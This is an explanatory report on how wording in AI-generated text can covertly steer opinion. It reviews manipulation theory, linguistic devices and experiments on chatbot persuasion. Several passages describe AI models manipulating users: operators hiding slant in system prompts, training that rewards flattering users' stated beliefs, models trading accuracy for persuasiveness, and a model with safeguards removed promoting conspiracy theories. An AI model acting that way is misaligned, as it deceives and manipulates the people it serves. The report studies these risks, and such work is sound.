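# Concealed influence in AI-generated text: how wording can steer opinion while hiding its aim

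## What concealed influence is and what can be hidden

Concealed influence means steering what people think or choose while hiding something about the steering from them. Writers can often do this without false statements, through word choice, emphasis and omission. Advertisers, press officers and propagandists did it long before computers could write. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI writing assistants, can now produce such text in large quantities, and they make it harder to tell who is trying to influence the reader.

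Take an invented case. A city council wants to charge drivers £6 a day to enter the centre. It expects traffic there to fall by a tenth and would spend the money on electric buses. Someone who drives in every working day would pay about £1,400 a year, and the outer districts, where many of these drivers live, have the fewest buses. Before it decides, the council sends a notice to every household. It could write:

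> The charge will cost no driver more than £50 a year.

That is deception. The statement is false, the council knows it, and anyone who finds the council's own estimate can prove it. The council could instead write:

> We want you to support the charge. We think less traffic and better buses are worth £6 a day. Drivers from the outer districts will pay the most, and you may think that unfair.

Here the council persuades openly. Readers know who is addressing them and what the council wants, and they can weigh its reasons and turn them down. A third draft runs:

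> Under the plan, the city centre gets relief from traffic. Drivers who still choose to bring a car in will contribute £6 a day to cleaner buses.

Nothing in it is false, and its tone is neutral. But "relief" presents traffic as an affliction, "still choose" presupposes that drivers have a good alternative, and "contribute" makes a compulsory payment sound like a gift. It also no longer mentions the outer districts. A reader who ends up supporting the charge has seen no argument she could dispute, and she may not realise that anyone was trying to persuade her.

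### Aim, means and party served

In the "relief" notice, the council hides its aim, which is to gain support, and its means, which is to use a few loaded words in place of an argument. It does not hide whom the notice serves, but a writer can hide that too, even in a text that otherwise looks honest. Suppose the company that hopes to run the cameras had secretly paid for the second notice, which openly asks for support. Readers would still see every argument in it, but they would lack a fact that many of them would want before deciding how far to trust it.

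A writer can disclose one of these things and still hide another. If the council added "we want your support" to the "relief" notice, it would reveal its aim but not change the loaded words. Adding a sponsor's name at the foot of the page wouldn't change them either.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether manipulation requires hiding the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or how the text was produced. If hiding how the text was produced were enough, all unlabelled AI writing would be manipulative. That seems too broad, because an unlabelled AI-written bus timetable doesn't steer anyone.

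### Who the writer is when a model writes

If a council officer drafts the notice by hand, the officer is the writer and the council is responsible for it. If the officer asks a language model for a draft, the slant in the text may come from several sources. The officer, as the user, may have asked for wording that would keep complaints down. The operator, meaning the company or person that deploys the model and sets its instructions, may have had its own aims, and so may the developer that trained the model. Some philosophers would also count the model itself as a possible source.

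An operator can hide influence in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model that the user usually never sees. For example, a firm that sells both writing software and road cameras to councils could instruct the model to describe traffic charges warmly. A council officer who used the software to draft a notice would then sign and send it without knowing that it serves the firm's interests.

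Training can produce a lean that nobody wrote down as an instruction. A model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. If the writers of that text mostly describe traffic charges as a relief rather than a burden, the model will tend to do the same. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on chosen examples or on ratings of its answers, and the kinds of answer that raters prefer become more common. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of covert patterns in model output, notes that such patterns often appear when training rewards models for conforming to users' stated beliefs. An officer who mentions that she favours the charge might then get a more positive account of it than a colleague who does not.

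The same paper uses "hidden intention" to mean a covert, goal-directed pattern that can steer users. The word "intention" is a little misleading, since the pattern need not come from deliberate misuse. The pattern may also be hard to trace. An investigator could in principle obtain and read a system prompt, but a slant from training is spread across billions of numerical settings inside the model, with no text to read. Such a slant can still be deliberate, because a developer can fine-tune it into the model.

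### Manipulation as hidden influence

Philosophers have long disagreed about what separates manipulation from other kinds of influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the account that best fits the "relief" notice: "manipulation is hidden influence". More fully, it defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. The influence is covert if they are not conscious of it and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was influencing them.

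On this account, persuasion and coercion differ morally, but both happen in the open, whether by offering reasons or by taking away options. Deception is only one kind of manipulation. Someone who wants a partner to clean the house can lie that the partner's mother is coming to visit, but he can also play on guilt or present true information in a way that favours one reading of it. Susser and colleagues think the deepest harm of manipulation is to autonomy. People mostly cope with the influences around them because they can notice an influence and allow for it. They cannot allow for one they do not know about, so they end up acting for reasons they would not recognise as their own.

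Klenk gives the fullest argument against this view in *(Online) Manipulation*, where he claims that some manipulation is obvious to its victim. In one case, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father does not want his daughter to visit New York. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may see exactly what he is doing. In another case, a woman who works in online marketing starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

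A defender might not share these intuitions, so Klenk also gives an argument that doesn't depend on them. If manipulation has to be hidden, then an attempt that the target detects isn't manipulation. Suppose a car salesman tells a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in that car. If the buyer sees through the line, then on this view no manipulation has taken place, even though the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a more gullible customer. Klenk thinks this places responsibility on the victim instead of the manipulator. It implies that victims could have prevented the manipulation by being sharper, and it encourages governments to educate the public when they ought to restrain the manipulators.

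In his 2024 paper, he adds that the criterion is vague, because its defenders must specify what has to be hidden, and that it is too broad. Much ordinary decision-making relies on processes that people are not aware of, and triggering one of them is often harmless.

The best reply is to define manipulation by the attempt to hide, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The salesman then manipulates, or tries to, even when the buyer sees what he is doing. Klenk considers this definition but rejects it, partly because Susser and colleagues do and partly because it would weaken the link between growing hidden influence online and growing manipulation. Neither reason seems decisive. Susser and colleagues call attempted covertness central to manipulation, and say only that the manipulator has not *succeeded* unless the target stays unaware. As for the link, researchers can look for and count attempts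 to hide an influence, perhaps more easily than successes.

The reply does not resolve the counterexample of the father's guilt trip. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield propose instead that the manipulator's intentions must be obscure. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. It seems better to accept that manipulation can occur without concealment, and that open guilt trips and nagging are manipulation of a kind this report does not cover.

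Klenk holds that people manipulate when they choose a means of influence because it works, and not because it would reveal to the target whatever reasons there are. His 2024 paper applies this to a website owner who lets software test several designs and automatically install the most effective one. If that design tricks customers, nobody intended a trick, but the owner did not care how the sales came about. An operator that trains a model to maximise sign-ups is in much the same position. Klenk's account would be too broad as a definition of concealed influence, since people can be openly indifferent to reasons. But an investigator can look for this indifference even when nobody in the chain set out to deceive.

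### The working definition

In this report, concealed influence means steering a reader's opinion or choice while hiding the aim, the means or the party served. Hiding any one of these is enough. The definition depends on how a user, operator or developer wrote the text or set up the system that produced it, so the influence still counts as concealed if a reader happens to notice it.

A text is slanted when it favours one side without anyone intending it to. Readers may find slant as hard to notice as concealed influence. Slant can also become concealed influence if an operator discovers that its model favours one side, likes the result and keeps quiet about it.

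The words alone often don't show which of these a text is. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, depending on why the speaker chose those words.

Any description of the charge will favour some view of it, but the council can still avoid choosing words to influence readers without their noticing. The definition therefore does not condemn all writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about nudges, which are small changes to how a choice appears that make one option likelier. Nudges are sometimes defended on the grounds that every choice has to be presented somehow. The encyclopedia replies that passengers in a packed subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

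### How researchers measure a shift in opinion

To find out whether the "relief" notice changes people's opinions, a researcher would usually ask them how far they agree with a statement such as "The city should introduce the charge", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). She would randomly assign some people to read the notice and others to a control group, then compare the average answers. Without a control group, she could ask the same people before and after they read it, but a week of bad traffic in between might explain the change.

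If the control group reads nothing, the comparison measures the effect of the whole notice, including the news that the money would pay for buses. The comparison isolates the effect of the wording only if the control group reads the same facts in plainer words.

Suppose the control group averages 4.0 and the "relief" readers 4.3. A gap of 0.3 on a seven-point scale is hard to compare with a gap on a hundred-point scale, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers vary:

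shift in SDs = (average of readers − average of control group) ÷ SD

With an SD of 1.5, the shift is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average "relief" reader is more favourable to the charge than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With only 200 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise, and the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.4 SD.

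For yes-or-no questions, percentage points are more common than standard deviations (SD). A rise in support from 40% to 46% is 6 percentage points, or about 0.12 SD. A headline writer could also correctly report it as a 15% increase.

An average shift in opinion does not show how many readers changed their views. A shift of 0.3 points might mean that nearly everyone moved slightly, or that one reader in ten moved three points and the rest did not move. A shift also does not establish that the influence was concealed. For that, researchers have to ask separately whether readers noticed a lean and whom they thought the text served. A reader may notice the lean and still be swayed, like the woman with the baby advertisements, or miss it and not be swayed.

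## The view that indirect wording escapes the reader's scrutiny

A resident who reads that the charge "will cost no driver more than £50 a year" can ask whether that is true, but the "relief" notice gives her much less to question. Some linguists and philosophers think indirect wording is dangerous because people check what it conveys less closely than what a writer openly asserts.

Lombardi Vallauri (2021), in *Manipulative Shallow Processing Induced by Presuppositions and Topics*, sets out the argument most fully. It starts from the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins, who suggested that as animals evolve signals to influence one another, their targets evolve "sales-resistance". Resistance depends on noticing the attempt to influence, and an assertion is the most open kind of attempt because the speaker presents a claim as their own and wants to be believed. People respond to assertions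 with what the psychologist Dan Sperber and colleagues call epistemic vigilance, the effort of judging whether a message and its source deserve trust. They make less of this effort when nobody seems to be trying to persuade them.

A writer can avoid the reader's scrutiny in two ways, which Lombardi Vallauri (2016), in *The "exaptation" of linguistic implicit strategies*, calls hiding the content and hiding the responsibility. Hints and vague phrases hide the content, so readers have to supply it themselves, and people tend to trust conclusions that feel like their own. Other wording hides the responsibility by expressing the content openly but treating it as something everyone already accepts, so nobody appears to be claiming it. Because language arrives faster than anyone can examine it, readers have to save effort somewhere, and points that seem settled are an obvious place to do so.

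The philosopher Jennifer Saul makes a related argument about dog whistles, which are expressions that convey a message to only part of their audience. When a dog whistle is covert, even the people it influences do not notice it. Her best-known example is a television advertisement from the 1988 US presidential campaign about William Horton, a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on leave from prison. The advertisement never mentioned race, yet it seems to have influenced white voters with racial resentments until Jesse Jackson publicly called it racist, after which the effect faded. If that is right, the advertisement's influence depended on voters not recognizing its racial appeal.

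### Seven devices and their tests

Suppose the council promised that "the charge will end the daily gridlock", and an opponent replied that it will *not* end the daily gridlock. They disagree about the charge, but both take for granted that the centre has a daily gridlock, which the council has not shown. Linguists test for a *presupposition* like this by negating the sentence and checking whether the assumption remains. They call the words that produce it triggers, which here are the definite description "the daily gridlock" and the change-of-state verb "end". Words such as "again" and clauses beginning with "when" can also be triggers. To dispute a presupposition, the opponent has to break off the argument about the charge and ask whether the gridlock exists.

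An *implicature* depends on the reader's assumption that the writer is being cooperative. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people expect one another to give enough information, say what they believe to be true, be relevant and be clear. When a remark seems to break one of these maxims, they infer something that would make it fit. For example, a council notice might read, "Children in the city centre breathe traffic fumes every day. The charge starts in April." The second sentence seems irrelevant to the first unless the charge will make the air cleaner, so the reader supplies that link. A suggestion counts as an implicature only if the writer can cancel it without contradiction. The council could add "although we do not expect the air to change much", and the notice would be odd but consistent. Adding "although there is no gridlock" to the council's earlier promise would make the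 promise nonsensical.

If a council expects traffic to fall by a tenth but writes "significantly less traffic", a hopeful reader can picture half-empty streets that the council never promised. *Vagueness as an implicit-encoding persuasive strategy* (Mannaioli, Ansani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such *strategic vagueness* from ordinary imprecision. Leaving out a detail is cooperative if the writer doesn't know it or the reader doesn't need it. It becomes suspect when the writer knows the detail and the reader needs it but can't work it out from context. The test is to ask what would make the sentence false. "Up to 10% less traffic" is true even if traffic does not fall at all. Qualifiers like "up to", "can help" and "many experts" are called weasel words. In the 2019 European elections, Giorgia Meloni of the Italian right and Yannick Jadot of the French Greens each ran posters promising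 to "change everything" without naming a change, though their supporters wanted very different ones.

Another draft might read, "Concerns about traffic have been raised, and a decision has been taken to introduce a charge." This leaves out the *agent*, the person or body who acted. A reader can test for this by asking "by whom?" after each verb. Often the answer is obvious or dull, but the omission matters if the writer knows the answer and it would change how the reader takes the sentence, for instance if the concerns came from the company that hopes to run the cameras. Turning a verb into a noun has the same effect, since "the introduction of the charge" leaves out who introduces it. Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), in *ChatGPT for President!*, add that such nouns present the event as a settled fact and may therefore get less scrutiny.

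*Loaded words*, such as "contribute" in the "relief" notice, carry an evaluation along with their meaning. A *euphemism* is a loaded word or phrase that plays something down, such as "demand management measure" for the charge itself. One way to test for a loaded word is to replace it with the plainest word for the same thing. If the facts stay the same but the sentence becomes less persuasive, the original word was adding to its persuasive effect. But there may be no neutral replacement. "Charge", "fee" and "tax" each imply a slightly different judgment, so the test compares two wordings and cannot measure how far either is from neutral.

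The "relief" notice mentions the buses but leaves out the £1,400 a year and the outer districts. This is *selective emphasis*, and no single word in the notice shows it. Testing for it means listing what the writer knew, removing what the text includes, and checking whether the remaining facts mostly favour one side. A resident who has only the notice cannot do this.

Finally, the council might use a *metaphor*: "The city centre is choking, and the charge will let it breathe." This describes the street network as a person who cannot breathe. Some features of choking carry over to traffic, such as a blocked passage, severe harm and an urgent need for help. Others don't, since a choking person gains nothing from the obstruction, while cars bring in workers and customers. The features that carry over lead to the conclusion that the council should clear the blockage now and discuss the cost later.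 A reader can test the metaphor by writing out those features and conclusions, then trying a rival metaphor. If traffic is the city's "lifeblood", the same fall of a tenth becomes a loss of blood. Psychologists have separately tested whether such a switch changes readers' judgement.

These tests detect devices, but the presence of a device doesn't show that a text is manipulative. Presuppositions mainly save effort. Lombardi Vallauri shows this with a passage that asserts everything a normal speaker would take for granted. It begins "I exist. I was born. You have a mother" and becomes unbearably tedious within three lines. The theory also fits some devices better than others. "Contribute" is in the openly asserted part of its sentence, which readers are supposed to scrutinize, so if they fail to notice it, there must be some other reason.

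### Do readers check less?

The most famous evidence is a trick question that Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson published in 1981: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answered "two", although they knew the Ark was Noah's. The question presupposes that Moses took the animals, and the reader only has to supply the number. In a later experiment with statements, people noticed the error more often in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" than in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark".

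Elizabeth Loftus's eyewitness research suggests that the effect can last. In 1975 she showed 150 students a three-minute film in which a car hits a pram. Some then answered questions that presupposed things not in the film, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" Others answered direct questions, such as "Did you see a school bus?" A week later both groups answered the direct questions. Students who had been asked the questions with false presuppositions answered wrongly 29.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the others.

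In *Presupposition*, Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) find faults in this evidence, although they are sympathetic to the theory and Lombardi Vallauri is one of them. One of Loftus's two questions directs attention to the children and the other to the bus, so the second would make the missing bus easier to notice whatever effect presuppositions have. One group also saw the same questions twice, while the other saw new ones. The Moses statements vary which part of the sentence is the main point, which is not quite the same as varying whether the writer asserts or presupposes it.

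Their own experiment tried to separate the two. They analysed answers from 86 Italian adults who watched a short cartoon about a cat and then judged recorded sentences about it as true or false, or said they did not know. Some sentences asserted an error, and others presupposed it, either in the background or in the part the speaker stressed. A week later, participants judged the errors again, this time as plain assertions. Stressing the presupposed part did not appear to change how often people caught the error at once. It did affect what they remembered a week later, but only for definite descriptions, not for "when" clauses. The researchers take their results as further support for presupposition as a persuasive strategy. If so, its strength varies with the wording that triggers it and with the emphasis.

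If readers process presuppositions superficially, their brains should work less hard on them. But when Viviana Masia, Lombardi Vallauri and others recorded brain signals in 2017 while people read new information, they found signs of more effort when the information was presupposed than when it was asserted. Lombardi Vallauri replies that the extra effort goes into searching memory for something that is not there, which leaves less attention for judging whether it is true. He may be right, but both quick and laborious reading now count as signs of weak scrutiny, so neither can refute the theory. He accepts that nobody has yet found a brain signal for vigilance.

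The evidence that vague wording escapes scrutiny is weaker. Mannaioli and colleagues timed about 300 Italian speakers as they read short texts. In one, Francesco is laying a table for "many guests" with "few glasses" and fetches "some glasses". A second version has ten guests and eight glasses, and he again fetches "some glasses". The third is the same as the second, except that he fetches "two glasses". People read the wholly vague version fastest, which the researchers interpret as a sign that readers did not stop to work out what the words referred to. But the differences were small, and because the researchers timed the whole text, the numbers in the opening sentences may have been enough to slow readers down. When only the last phrase changed, from "some glasses" to "two glasses", the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers did not test what readers believed afterwards.

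Persuasive writers seem to favour these devices. Lombardi Vallauri and Masia examined about a million characters of Italian text of eight kinds and found that indirect wording of doubtful content took up 21% of political speeches but only 0.08% of university lectures. Part of this gap, however, must come from politicians making more doubtful claims overall. To show that they prefer to make such claims indirectly, one would also need to know how many they state outright.

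Together, the experiments make it likely that people miss some errors more easily when a sentence presupposes them. But the experiments differ greatly from the traffic charge case, because the participants had nothing at stake in the Ark, the bus or the glasses. A driver from the outer districts has £1,400 a year at stake, which gives her a reason to read "relief" with suspicion.

### Deniability

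Indirect wording can also protect the writer afterwards. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker, with Martin Nowak and James Lee, explained why with the example of a driver stopped for speeding. The driver does not know whether the police officer is honest. He can accept the ticket, offer a bribe openly, or remark that "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here".

| The driver's choice | If the officer takes bribes | If the officer is honest |
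|---|---|---|
| Offers nothing | Ticket | Ticket |
| Offers a bribe openly | Goes free | Arrest |
| Hints at a bribe | Goes free | Ticket |

The hint does at least as well as either alternative with both kinds of officer, because a corrupt officer will understand it and an honest one could not prove it in court. Lee and Pinker later found that people preferred indirect wording for a risky proposal when the listener was likely to be hostile and the potential consequences were serious (summarised in Skovgaard-Olsen and Collins, 2021).

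The notice about children and fumes gives the council the same protection. Hopeful parents will take it as a promise of cleaner air. If the air does not improve, the council can reply that it only said when the charge would start.

A speaker who cancels an implicature may still not be believed. *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke et al., 2018) adapts an example from Grice in which Mary fears that her husband is having an affair. Her friend Susy tells her, "I saw your husband with a woman the other day at the cinema." Susy knew that the woman was his sister. She can say without contradiction that she never meant to suggest an affair, but Mary is unlikely to believe her.

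The same researchers tested how much trust people lose when something they conveyed proves wrong. In one story, a manager returns to the office and finds the projector missing. One colleague tells her outright, "Louis removed it. It is at the central office." Another says only, "Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday." A third presupposes the point: "It was Louis who removed the projector." The manager later learns that somebody had misplaced the projector and that Louis had used a different one. Each participant compared two of the colleagues and chose which to punish with a demeaning task and which to ask for advice about a kindergarten.

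When one colleague had stated the falsehood and the other had implied it, 73% of participants (30 of 41) would rather ask the one who had implied it. In a repeat of the experiment, 70% chose the same way. When one colleague had presupposed the falsehood and the other had implied it, 77% would rather ask the one who had implied it. Whom participants punished did not differ significantly. The researchers found no reliable difference in trust or punishment between stating and presupposing, and a larger experiment with 151 people and more kinds of trigger found an almost even split.

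This complicates the idea that all indirect wording works the same way. If a resident finds out that there is no gridlock, the council should lose as much trust for presupposing it as for stating it. A presupposition can help the writer only while readers fail to notice it, whereas an implicature still gives the writer some protection after they do. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) report one explanation from the literature, that the audience is partly responsible for an implicature because it has to infer it.

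Lombardi Vallauri answers that the experiment measured a different kind of responsibility. Its participants judged deliberately, with the colleagues' words in front of them, after learning the truth. His claim is about what people process half-consciously as they read or listen. The distinction is fair, but it makes his theory narrower than it first appears, since presupposing something does not protect a writer from a critic who goes back to the text.

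People can miss what a speaker implies. In the comparisons that involved an implicature, 130 of 210 participants said that the colleague had not meant that the projector was gone, or that they did not know whether he had. A hint that so many people miss is safe for the speaker but not very effective. The researchers left these participants out of the main analysis, although including them gave the same pattern for trust. The colleague who mentioned Louis's presentation had also told the literal truth, which may be part of why people went on trusting him.

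*Commitment and communication* (2020) uses three studies of promises to argue against the view that people are less committed to what they imply than to what they say. The studies also looked at whether a speaker's commitment depends on how much the listener will rely on the promise. If it does, a council that hints at cleaner air to parents choosing where to live might get little protection from its indirect wording.

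### Presuppositions in speeches by politicians and by ChatGPT

Two small studies of political speeches in Italian and French, and of ChatGPT's imitations of them, counted only "potentially manipulative" presuppositions, which take for granted something doubtful or partisan. When Meloni promises to demolish "the Euromonster", for example, she presupposes that there is one. A reference to "the absence of international tourism" during the 2020 lockdowns would not count, because the absence was a fact.

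| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 |
| Date of the generated texts | 1 July 2023 | February 2024 |
| French politicians | Macron, Le Pen | Macron, Le Pen |
| Italian politicians | Meloni, Zingaretti | Meloni, Schlein |
| Texts | 8 real, 8 generated | 8 real, 8 generated |
| Doubtful presuppositions | 388 | 278 |
| Commonest trigger in real speeches | Definite descriptions | Definite descriptions |
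| Commonest trigger in generated texts | Change-of-state verbs | Change-of-state verbs |

In *Politicians vs ChatGPT* (2024), Garassino, Masia and colleagues told ChatGPT to imagine that it was a named politician at a rally. They gave it a few lines of a real speech to continue, mostly about Europe or immigration, and asked it to be persuasive. For all four politicians, the imitation contained more doubtful presuppositions per thousand words than the politician's own speeches. The paper's significance test does not settle whether that difference is reliable, because it compares how the presuppositions were spread across the four politicians, and the effect it measures is small.

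The politicians and ChatGPT differed more clearly in the kinds of presupposition they used. Politicians often used presuppositions to attack, with phrases such as "this soulless Europe". ChatGPT mostly used them to express a general attitude, and it repeated itself. Writing as each of the four politicians, from Le Pen on the right to Zingaretti on the left, it promised to build a better future. The researchers attribute this to the way the model predicts likely words, which leads it to reuse the genre's stock phrases.

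Garassino and colleagues repeated the exercise with ChatGPT-4 and found much the same pattern, although this second prompt did not ask for persuasion. They searched for six common change-of-state verbs, including "defend", "protect" and "build", and found 17 uses in the texts the model wrote as Elly Schlein, leader of Italy's Democratic Party, against 2 in her own speeches, which were longer. For Macron the counts were closer, at 13 and 10. The objects of these verbs suited each politician. In the model's texts, Le Pen wanted a Europe that "defends its borders" and Schlein wanted an open and multicultural one. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's efforts to make the model less hostile may have led it to use fewer definite descriptions, which tended to carry criticism in these texts. They could not check this because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

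Using more presuppositions does not make ChatGPT more manipulative. "Build a better future" may presuppose that the present is not good enough, but few listeners at a rally would dispute that. "The Euromonster" and "your inhuman decree", both from real speeches, presuppose much more that a listener might dispute. On the theory's own terms, a presupposition is manipulative if it conveys a claim the reader would have rejected had she stopped to consider it, and neither study measured whether readers would have done so.

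The counts are also fragile. Two of the researchers decided together which presuppositions were doubtful, dropped any they could not agree on, and did not calculate how often they had agreed before discussion. The generated texts were shorter than the real ones, the second study reused most of the first one's human speeches, and each prompt contributed only one text. Both models are now several generations old. The prompts asked for a party leader's speech at a rally, which encourages slogans, so we cannot infer from the results how many doubtful presuppositions a model would use if a council officer simply asked for a clear notice about a traffic charge.

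## The view that facts and arguments, not wording, change minds

Researchers who measure how far AI shifts people's opinions have mostly credited its arguments, not its phrasing. On this view, a chatbot would win a resident over to the traffic charge by giving her two dozen relevant claims about congestion, bus times and air quality within a few minutes, and whether it called the charge a "relief" would matter much less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) examined how chatbots shifted voters' opinions in three countries and concluded that the models relied on relevant facts and evidence, not on sophisticated psychological techniques.

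### Counting the claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in Science. Nearly 77,000 UK adults took part, and most talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

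Each model received one of eight instructions at random. One was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, to show that similar people agreed, to appeal to the person's moral values, to draw out the person's views before arguing, or to use techniques from parliamentary debates. The seventh let the model mix these methods freely, and the last was only to be as persuasive as possible.

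The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction. Appealing to moral values and encouraging people to talk both did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model personal information about the participant, which many people fear, added less than one point.

To find out why, the researchers measured *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. "Traffic would fall by a tenth" would count, unlike "traffic is a nightmare". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted about 467,000 claims from the conversations. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated strongly with the model's (0.87 out of a maximum of 1). Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

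The researchers then predicted the average number of claims for every combination of model, training method and instruction. These predictions accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion overall, and 75% among models that had received their developers' own final training. These are large shares for a single factor, but the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own. An instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more expert or answer objections more directly, and either could persuade people.

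The same changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. A model with web search rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the facts-and-evidence instruction and 78% with another. In a separate test, a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least a dozen drafts. For openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

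That does not mean falsehoods persuade better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models run out of reliable facts as they add claims and then turn to weaker material. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it was no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

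The experiment also does little to weaken the case against indirect wording. None of the eight instructions kept the facts the same and changed only the words, and nobody counted the presuppositions or loaded words in the replies. The results show that evidence works better than storytelling as a general approach, but not whether "relief" works better than "reduction" in a message that contains the same evidence.

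### Against expert persuaders

If models persuade by supplying many claims quickly, they should lose their advantage over people when they have to write as slowly and briefly as people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people and models argued for positions on ten UK policies. Participants did not know whether their partner was human.

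| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

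The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, they chose the issues themselves, and the best persuaders could win up to £1,000. Even so, no individual's estimated effect exceeded the models' average. The coaching tool showed debaters how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

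The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants also rated the slower, briefer models lower, especially on the strength of their arguments and on how much participants had learned from them. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as much.

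This is good evidence that the volume of text matters, but the tie fits the claim-counting explanation less well than it seems to. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The restricted models made about 12 and persuaded no better. The debaters seem to have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing or expressing their claims better. Wording could explain part of the difference, although nobody has tested that.

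Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Where the results disagree

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies with a total of 17,422 participants. On average, AI and human persuaders were almost equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 SD in the AI's favour and a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. But the studies' 12 estimates varied, and chance would explain only about a quarter of that variation.

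Their search ended in May 2025, and most of the estimates came from older models or single messages, so later experiments on conversations with stronger models don't contradict their result. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from interaction, though its experiments were smaller. Residents can't get another 300 words in reply when they object to a printed council notice, so we should not assume that it would have the same advantage as a chatbot.

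Information does not always make AI more persuasive, even in conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave four models the same instruction to use facts and evidence and compared it with a plain request to persuade. Averaged over the models, the instruction made no clear difference. Three models became slightly more persuasive, but the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

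Facts may also change what people think more than what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to get people to sign real petitions. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by almost 24 points. The methods that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures in either of the two experiments.

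### How gullible are people?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason to expect good arguments to win. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much less gullible than most people assume. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider who is speaking, and give more weight to strong arguments than to weak ones. He thinks this is why most attempts at mass persuasion fail. Mercier and Lombardi Vallauri agree that people have this epistemic vigilance, but they disagree about how easily a writer can get past it.

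*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, gives a reason for doubt. A deceptive writer can choose whatever claims seem most convincing, without being limited to true ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigning a model to argue for or against it. With most of its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The two effects did not differ reliably in size, although the theories were overwhelmingly false. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than those against them.

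People in the expert comparison were no better at spotting falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Mercier's argument. People may judge whether a claim is plausible and relevant but be unable to tell whether it is true without looking it up, which few will do during a conversation.

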